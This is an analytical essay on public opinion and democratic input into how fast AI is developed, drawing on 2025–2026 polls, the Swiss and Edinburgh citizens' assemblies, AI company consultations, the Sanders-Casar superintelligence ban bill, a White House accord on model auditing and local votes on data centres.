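Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting a pause. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Depending on the country, 45.1% to 50.8% favoured a pause and 30.6% to 39.8% favoured carrying on, IRTAFAX (2026) reports. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest in Germany, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

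One option was that AI is already good enough, so developers should pause to reduce the risks. The other was that they should continue, to gain "significant benefits". The first option combines two opinions, so someone who thinks today's AI is poor but dangerous might have hesitated to choose it.

In the American part of the poll, 48% of 2,064 adults chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Kamala Harris's 2024 voters preferred a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump's by 44% to 40%.

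Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, got a larger majority that month when it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. The firm published the results the day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, so most respondents had probably answered before they heard about it.

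Part of the 20-point gap between 48% and 68% comes from people who gave no opinion. Among those who gave one, 61% chose a pause in Politico's poll and 73% supported the bill in Data for Progress's. The remaining 12 points could come from the samples, since likely voters differ from all adults, or from the questions. Politico's respondents had to choose between a pause and the benefits of carrying on, whereas Data for Progress asked people to support or oppose one proposal.

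Answers change again when a poll offers a milder option than a pause. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that, given four options for AI companies, 47% of Americans wanted them to slow down and only 30% wanted them to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to carry on would therefore probably prefer a slowdown.

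Support for preventing superintelligence goes back at least to September 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. Vox reported that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent it. ChatGPT was then less than a year old, and probably few respondents had thought much about superintelligence.

### Sponsors and the choices they offer

The AI Policy Institute favours caution on AI, and its polls tend to find large majorities for caution. In July 2023, 72% of the 1,001 people in its first poll preferred slowing AI down and 8% preferred speeding it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to ban superintelligence, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults. Nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers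 prove that advanced AI is safe, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

A poll's sponsor can influence the result without faking anything, by choosing the questions and which answers to publicise. AI Impacts compared several American polls from 2023, which show how much these choices matter. Public First gave people the option of saying that development should continue at about the same pace, and this was the most popular answer. The AI Policy Institute had people read brief arguments first, and 82% then agreed that "we should go slowly and deliberately".

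The table compares those two results with later American ones, including polls described in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and by Fox News.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Middle answer | Other answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, 2023 | Slow down: 33% | Same pace: 39% | Accelerate: 11% | AI Impacts |
| AI Policy Institute, 2023 | Go slowly and deliberately: 82% | None reported | Speed up: 8% | AI Impacts |
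| Axios Harris, May 2025 | Go slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs come later: 77% | None | Go quickly, even with mistakes: 23% | Axios |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful approach to manage risks: 80% | None | Rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China: 20% | Fox News |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | Pause: 48% | None | Continue: 31% | The Blaze |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast: 64% | About right: 27% | Too slow: 8% | Los Angeles Times |

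The share of people choosing the cautious answer ranges from 33% to 82% across polls. Some of that range reflects a real change in opinion over three years, but both extremes come from 2023. In a poll of 2,000 people, chance moves a result by only about 2.2 points either way, so the wording of the question matters far more than the sample size. Support for going faster varies much less, and was at most 11% in every poll here that let people approve of the present pace.

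Polls on whether AI is good or bad also need careful reading. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that 42% of voters thought AI would be more helpful in future and 39% more harmful. The polls had different sponsors, but they also asked different questions, and a person can expect AI to help society and still fear its effect on their own job.

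### Questions that mention China

Naming competition with China in a poll question doesn't appear to raise support for building AI quickly, which suggests that this argument doesn't persuade most Americans. About 20% chose speed when a Fox News question gave staying ahead of countries like China as the reason to go fast, compared with 23% when an Axios Harris question gave earlier breakthroughs as the reason. Neither question offered a middle answer. The polls were seven months apart and differed in other ways, so this is only a rough test.

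The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll with YouGov included five versions of the argument that America must beat China, and most respondents rejected each one. For example, 67% wanted to limit how powerful AI models can become even if American companies might then fall behind China, and 14% disagreed.

In June 2024 the institute asked again, interviewing 1,040 Americans. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reports that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the question described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone could have chosen it because they were worried about China.

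Politico's poll is a harder test because it asked directly about falling behind. In Britain and Canada, 53% accepted falling behind other countries if that made AI safer. Nearly half of Trump voters said the United States must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. These splits are much closer than 80% to 20%. It is easy to agree that a country should be "careful", and many people may believe it can do that and still stay in front.

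AP-NORC asked Americans how important several goals were for their government, without making them choose between the goals. About 80% said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Most Americans evidently rank control higher, but the results don't show how many would support slowing down while Chinese companies carried on.

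### Asia, Africa and other regions

People in many other countries are more positive about AI than Americans are. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that in a separate Pew survey of 37 countries, more people expected AI to destroy jobs than to create them, and worries were especially common in high-income countries. The two findings are compatible, since people may enjoy using AI and still expect it to destroy jobs.

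In an earlier Pew survey, 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with half of Americans, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults, by phone in most rich countries and in person in countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025).

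Many of these people knew little about AI. The share who had heard a lot about it ranged from 53% in Japan to 12% in Kenya, IT-Online reports. Trust in government may also explain part of the difference, because people who expect their government to handle the risks have less reason to worry about them. In India, 89% of people trusted their country to regulate AI effectively.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, covering 32 countries, also finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more nervous. But people elsewhere worry about AI too. Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam, about their main concerns for the next five years. Just over a third included AI development, more than chose immigration or energy security, according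 to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

These findings concern hopes and worries, not how fast companies should build AI. Someone in India who is excited about AI might still want its development to slow down, so the surveys can't show that Asians or Africans would reject a pause. But we can't assume that the American majorities for caution hold worldwide. Pew's 2025 survey also left out China, whose citizens' views matter as much as any for an agreement between rivals.

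### How firmly people hold these views

Many people have not decided whether AI is good or bad. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that in a nine-country survey, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits. Nearly half of Germans chose a pause when a Public First poll offered that option. These answers may be consistent, because uncertainty can be a good reason to want more time.

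When Gallup's researchers asked people whether AI made them feel more hopeful or more worried, many resisted the choice. One Indian participant was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". The research group Rethink Priorities warns that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot. It also tried to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the pollster wants.

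Views on AI also depend on how people expect it to affect jobs. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) describes an 11-country survey from spring 2024 that gave people different accounts of AI at work. Respondents wanted the strictest rules when companies cut jobs without making extra profit, and much looser rules when AI also created jobs. A government that promised new jobs might therefore win over some of the people who now want AI to slow down.

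Other evidence suggests the general attitude is stable. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans the same question in late winter and early summer. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65% the first time and 68% the second.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, expects the fear to fade. He told Politico that most people have heard frightening stories about AI without feeling its benefits, but that they will feel them in time. In five of the six countries, at least a third of respondents rarely or never used AI. In Annenberg's data, 34% of heavy users hold negative views of it, against 46% of non-users, though people who already like AI are also more likely to use it. Young Americans, however, have taken up AI widely and are turning against it. In June 2026, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited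 about AI, the first majority in that age group, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good.

### Whether the issue decides votes

Voters who want caution on AI need candidates who offer it, but many Americans trust neither party on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. Only about half of those who identify with a party thought it was the better one on AI. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026 also found distrust of both parties, and 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, according to The Washington Times (2026).

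Data centres are more likely to decide a vote, because they affect particular places. Common Dreams reported that William Lawrence won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by appealing to voters' fears about data centres. But a person can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no opinion on how fast companies should train models. Lakshya Jain, a pollster at the magazine The Argument, said that anyone who claims to know the political implications of AI "is lying, honestly".

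Polls also find much more agreement on caution than on who should enforce it. When Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In 2025, 97% of Americans told Gallup that AI safety should be subject to rules. But 54% thought the government should write them and 53% thought companies should write them together, so some people must have chosen both. More people (72%) wanted outside experts to test AI systems for safety. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

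That 86% is good evidence that Americans would accept some delay in return for safety, since the question stated the tradeoff. The 68% for the Sanders and Casar bill is weaker evidence of support for that particular law, because people could support it in a poll without deciding how long a pause should last, what evidence should end it, or whether it should continue if China refuses to join. An interview of a few minutes can't show whether people would still back the bill after hearing the best arguments on both sides, or would prefer the slowdown that 47% chose in Quinnipiac's poll.

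## Assemblies, consultations and laws: how the public has been involved so far

Unlike poll respondents, members of a citizens' assembly hear evidence and argue with one another before they answer. Forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland took part in one on AI in November 2025. They remarked that AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up, but they made no proposal about its speed.

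### The Swiss assembly

The AI centre at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 people whose addresses the Federal Statistical Office had picked at random. Of these, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of those were willing to spend two weekends on the subject. The organisers then drew 40 by a lottery weighted so that the group would resemble the region in age, sex, education and political views.

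| | Answered the survey (734) | Volunteered (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the left (0 to 3 on a ten-point scale) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| On the right (8 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The lottery removed the surplus of graduates among the volunteers but made up only part of the shortage of people on the political right. It could not correct for interest in the subject, because all 40 people chosen came from the 2.5% of those contacted who were willing to spend four days on it.

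On the first weekend, the members heard from experts and two members of parliament, then sorted their concerns into eight groups. On the second, they cut these to five issues and voted on the final wording of 20 proposals. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent audit body, a label that certifies human work, a task force on cybercrime, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

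The members chose their own issues, so they could have taken up the pace of development. In their opening message they wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics", and they called on politicians to hurry. They also asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. But two of their proposals would strengthen AI research, and none would slow it. This makes sense for a Swiss group, since Swiss law could not stop a training run in California. In a survey of the region, 63% of respondents were concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

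By the end, members felt more favourable towards AI on average, a statistically significant shift. Learning more may have eased some of their fears. Their teachers may also have influenced them, since the professor who gave the introductory lecture works at the centre that organised and partly paid for the event. One proposal was for lasting research funds for institutions that include EPFL. Members, however, rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. An assembly on how fast to build AI would need more care, because the experts disagree much more, and members would have to hear both from people who want a ban and from people who think delay will lead to deaths.

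The 20 proposals are not binding, and the organisers call them a "working basis" for further debate. Swiss citizens can, however, force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures within 18 months.

### The Edinburgh exchange

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports on a shorter event, a one-day meeting of 99 people that its designer, Oliver Escobar, calls a stakeholder assembly. Participants came from central and local government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, so many of them dealt with AI at work. The event was useful for bringing institutions together, but its participants were a poor sample of the population.

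They worked on skills, computing infrastructure, health data and democratic oversight. They recommended, among other things, that private companies should get access to Scottish health records only if the public benefits, and that new commercial data centres in Scotland should set up trusts for the communities around them. How fast companies should develop AI was not one of the themes. The main recommendation to the British government was to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, which could take up that question. The university cannot make the Scottish or British government respond.

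### Why Ireland's government acted and France's disappointed

In 2012 Ireland set up a convention of 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. The government promised to answer each recommendation in parliament within four months and, if it agreed, to say when it would hold any referendum. The convention recommended legalizing same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in May 2015. A later assembly of 99 citizens recommended in April 2017 that Ireland remove its constitutional restrictions on abortion. A parliamentary committee took up the recommendation, and 66% of voters backed the change in May 2018.

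France gave its assembly a much broader task. From October 2019, 150 people chosen by lot looked for fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They delivered 149 in June 2020, and he immediately rejected three. Ministers and parliament then weakened many of the others. The assembly wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours. Assembly members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

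Three differences probably explain most of the contrast with France, where members had only one man's promise to rely on. Irish members answered narrow questions, such as whether to change one article of the constitution, so everyone could see whether the government had followed the answer. The government had also committed to reply by a set date. And only a referendum can amend the Irish constitution, so once the government put the question to voters, ministers could not weaken the result.

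Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and the Irish procedure had gaps. The government had to respond to recommendations but did not have to act on them, so it could agree to hold a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16 and then drop it. Politicians also had their own reason to use an assembly on abortion, since many of them had avoided the subject for years.

The Irish experience suggests that questions about AI should be specific, such as "Should a company have to prove that it can shut down every copy of a model before training a stronger one?" A government can't claim to have followed the answer while doing something else, as it easily could if it had asked for "a national AI strategy", one of the Swiss assembly's objectives.

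### Consultations by AI companies

The companies have reached far more people than the assemblies have. The table draws on Landemore's account of the main exercises.

| Exercise | Who took part | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Community Forum, 2022 | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | Bullying in its virtual reality platform |
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a model to follow |
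| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams, from nearly 1,000 applicants | Ways of asking the public about the use of AI |
| Meta's Community Forums, 2023 and 2024 | More than 1,000 people each time | How open chatbots should be with users, cultural sensitivity, how long to keep data |
| Anthropic's AI interviewer, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | How people use AI and what they hope to use it for |

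These exercises concerned how a product should behave once it exists, not how fast it should be developed. Anthropic's interviewer asked some questions that Landemore does not list, but it surveyed people's hopes and habits and did not ask whether the company should train its next model.

Anthropic's 2023 project with the Collective Intelligence Project produced the clearest result. Anthropic trained and tested a model on principles the public had helped write, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard model, whose principles came from Anthropic's staff. Landemore concludes that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. One experiment supports that conclusion for bias, which researchers can measure, but nobody can check in the same way whether a public decision to slow AI development was a good one.

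Anthropic did not make the practice permanent. A small internal team wrote the new constitution for Claude published in January 2026, with suggestions from outside experts and from the model. OpenAI's programme paid only for prototypes, and none of the companies has to act on what people told them.

### Landemore's three stages

Landemore's own plan would use the companies' reach and then gradually shift control of the process away from them. She would prefer to hold in-person assemblies in as many countries as possible, ending in a global one, as she, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang proposed earlier. But she suspects that the world doesn't have the few years this would take, so her plan starts with a faster stage.

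In the first stage, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Within months, AI models would turn the answers into a short statement that most people could accept, with separate results for each region where opinions differ.

In the second stage, people would meet online for discussions moderated by AI systems. They would test the first draft, replace parts of it, and give reasons in their own words. In the third stage, countries would hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, would then confirm, amend or replace the earlier text.

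The first stage would be the least representative, because it leaves out everyone who doesn't use a chatbot. Interviewing more users would not fix this. Suppose a quarter of the world's people use chatbots, and that 60% of those users want faster development but only 40% of everyone else does. Interviews with 81,000 randomly chosen users would give a figure of 60%, accurate to about a third of a percentage point. The consultation would therefore report a majority for faster development, when only 45% of the world's people want it. Landemore concedes that such a draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions, and that later generations corrected them rather than throwing them out.

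That correction took more than a century in some countries. If AI develops as fast as she fears, the second and third stages may never happen, leaving the least representative text in force.

The companies that the plan relies on would also control the result, since their models would group the answers. Landemore suggests having several models argue over the draft, which would leave a record of the positions they dropped, but the same few companies would own those models too. A stronger safeguard would be to give the anonymous answers to universities in several countries and have each write its own summary. Large differences between the summaries would show where the summarising had shaped the result.

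Her questions also leave out how fast AI is developed. Someone who thinks companies are moving too fast could say so under "what should it never be allowed to do", but most people would probably talk about deepfakes or jobs, as the Swiss did. The consultation would need a direct question about speed, and companies have little reason to ask it.

The first two stages take much less time than the third, turning recommendations into law. Anthropic's 81,000 interviews took a week, and Meta's 2022 forum showed that thousands of people can deliberate online in small groups. The Swiss assembly published its report three months after it met. Ireland's abortion referendum, by contrast, came 19 months after its assembly first met and 13 months after the members voted. On that timetable, an assembly that opened in January 2027 would lead to a referendum in August 2028, five months after OpenAI's target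 date for an automated AI researcher. A government could save months by drafting the law while the assembly was still sitting.

The resulting constitution for AI would have no legal force. Landemore would pressure governments to join by excluding those that refused from joint safety research and from favourable deals on computing power and chips. Exclusion would be a serious threat to a country that imports its chips, but would matter least to the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

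### The bill to ban superintelligence

Laws can bind the companies, and the most far-reaching proposal in Congress comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In his office's announcement of 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders argues that the American people must determine AI's future. He introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later.

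The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out the main terms. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would regulate any system that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train, and its secretary would adjust that threshold every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had its safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. The pause would therefore have no fixed end, and slow hiring would prolong it. The threshold is ten times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues want for a treaty, but some recent models may still fall below it, since Kaplan says that many of Anthropic's 2026 models took far fewer than 10²⁶ calculations.

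Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that after the pause, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and the department could order them to take a dangerous system off the internet or make it unusable. People who recklessly broke certain rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could also face what the bill calls a "corporate death penalty", according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

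The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so its definition matters. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary the sponsors released before introducing the bill, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include human-level AI. The Standard describes the introduced bill as covering AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, which is narrower. Both versions also cover any system able to overpower humanity or deprive it of control.

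Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Both versions were still in committee in early November. Democrats won the House and the Senate that month, and Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence the day after the election. Unfinished bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. To become law, the bills would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both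 chambers. Trump has said of AI, "I will never stifle the growth", and his term runs until January 2029.

If Congress passed the bill, voters would have the same say in it as in any other law, which is more than they have had in any company's decision so far. The bill would give them little say beyond that, though. The sponsors' summary describes a board of expert advisers but no panel of ordinary citizens, so officials would decide how much risk is acceptable when they approve a model. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, the bill does not make lifting the ban depend on public support, so if the public changed its mind, it would have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

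A majority of likely voters backed the proposal in September's poll, but a citizens' assembly could examine details such as the 10²⁵ threshold and the open-ended pause much better than a poll can.

### What the president did without Congress

President Trump acted faster than Congress, by executive order and by agreement with AI companies. In June 2026 he ordered the government to set up a voluntary process for examining frontier models before their release. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, links the order to worries about models' ability to hack into computer systems. The Standard notes that Executive Order 14409 rules out any compulsory licence for new models.

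On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It did so without a vote in Congress or any public consultation. Anthropic restored the models 19 days later, on 1 July. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the administration had in effect created a licensing system. Many supporters of a pause want a government to have this kind of power, but a later administration could use it to favour a company as easily as to restrain one.

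On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord covers today's frontier models, because Trump had ordered officials that day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In a poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% preferred "super intelligence".

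Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, each promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring worked, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. CityNews' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were also at the lunch, but neither company signed.

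Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, as Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'*, it also sets no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. If each company hires its own auditor, the auditor will depend on that company for its fee.

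The companies met officials again on 3 December and set the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. Nothing requires the auditors to finish by a set date or their results to be made public.

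None of the commitments concerns the pace of development. On the morning of the signing, Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI or support calls for "guardrails", CityNews reports. By evening he had signed a document accepting outside audits and the possibility that Congress might one day make them law. Eastland connects the shift to the coming elections. More than seven in ten voters told Quinnipiac they preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails. Public opinion may have influenced the president, but voters had no part in writing the document.

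The administration has promised one consultation. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, it must report on AI's risks and opportunities after consulting consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. This is the widest list of participants in any federal step on AI in 2026. But officials will choose whom to hear, organised groups will find it much easier to take part than individuals, and the Force can disregard what it hears.

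States have gone further than the federal government in making AI rules mandatory. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, Illinois requires safety audits and California has created a process for approving AI auditors. Elected legislators passed these laws, so voters had about as much influence over them as over other state laws.

### The votes on data centres

Voters have made binding decisions on one part of the AI industry, the data centres that house its chips. On 3 November 2026, people in ten states voted on 41 local measures concerning data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 40 in which they favoured limits. They adopted five complete bans and 12 partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of certain developments, including data centres.

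Members of the public proposed many of the measures as well as voting on them, with more than half beginning as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Technology companies and their allies lost almost everywhere, despite outspending local campaigners by about 100 to 1, by one campaign group's estimate. In Kansas, voters imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports. These votes are harder to ignore than the results of any assembly or company consultation on AI.

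These votes are weak evidence of what people want for AI itself, since electricity bills and noise drove much of the opposition, according to Tom's Hardware. They affect the pace of AI development indirectly. Many of the measures, especially in the Midwest, cap a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. If an Nvidia H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 25 megawatts would run about 18,000 of them. Pre-training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so the cap keeps most frontier training sites out of a town but allows smaller data centers. However, state law often protects projects that are already approved, and a company that loses a vote can look for land in another county.
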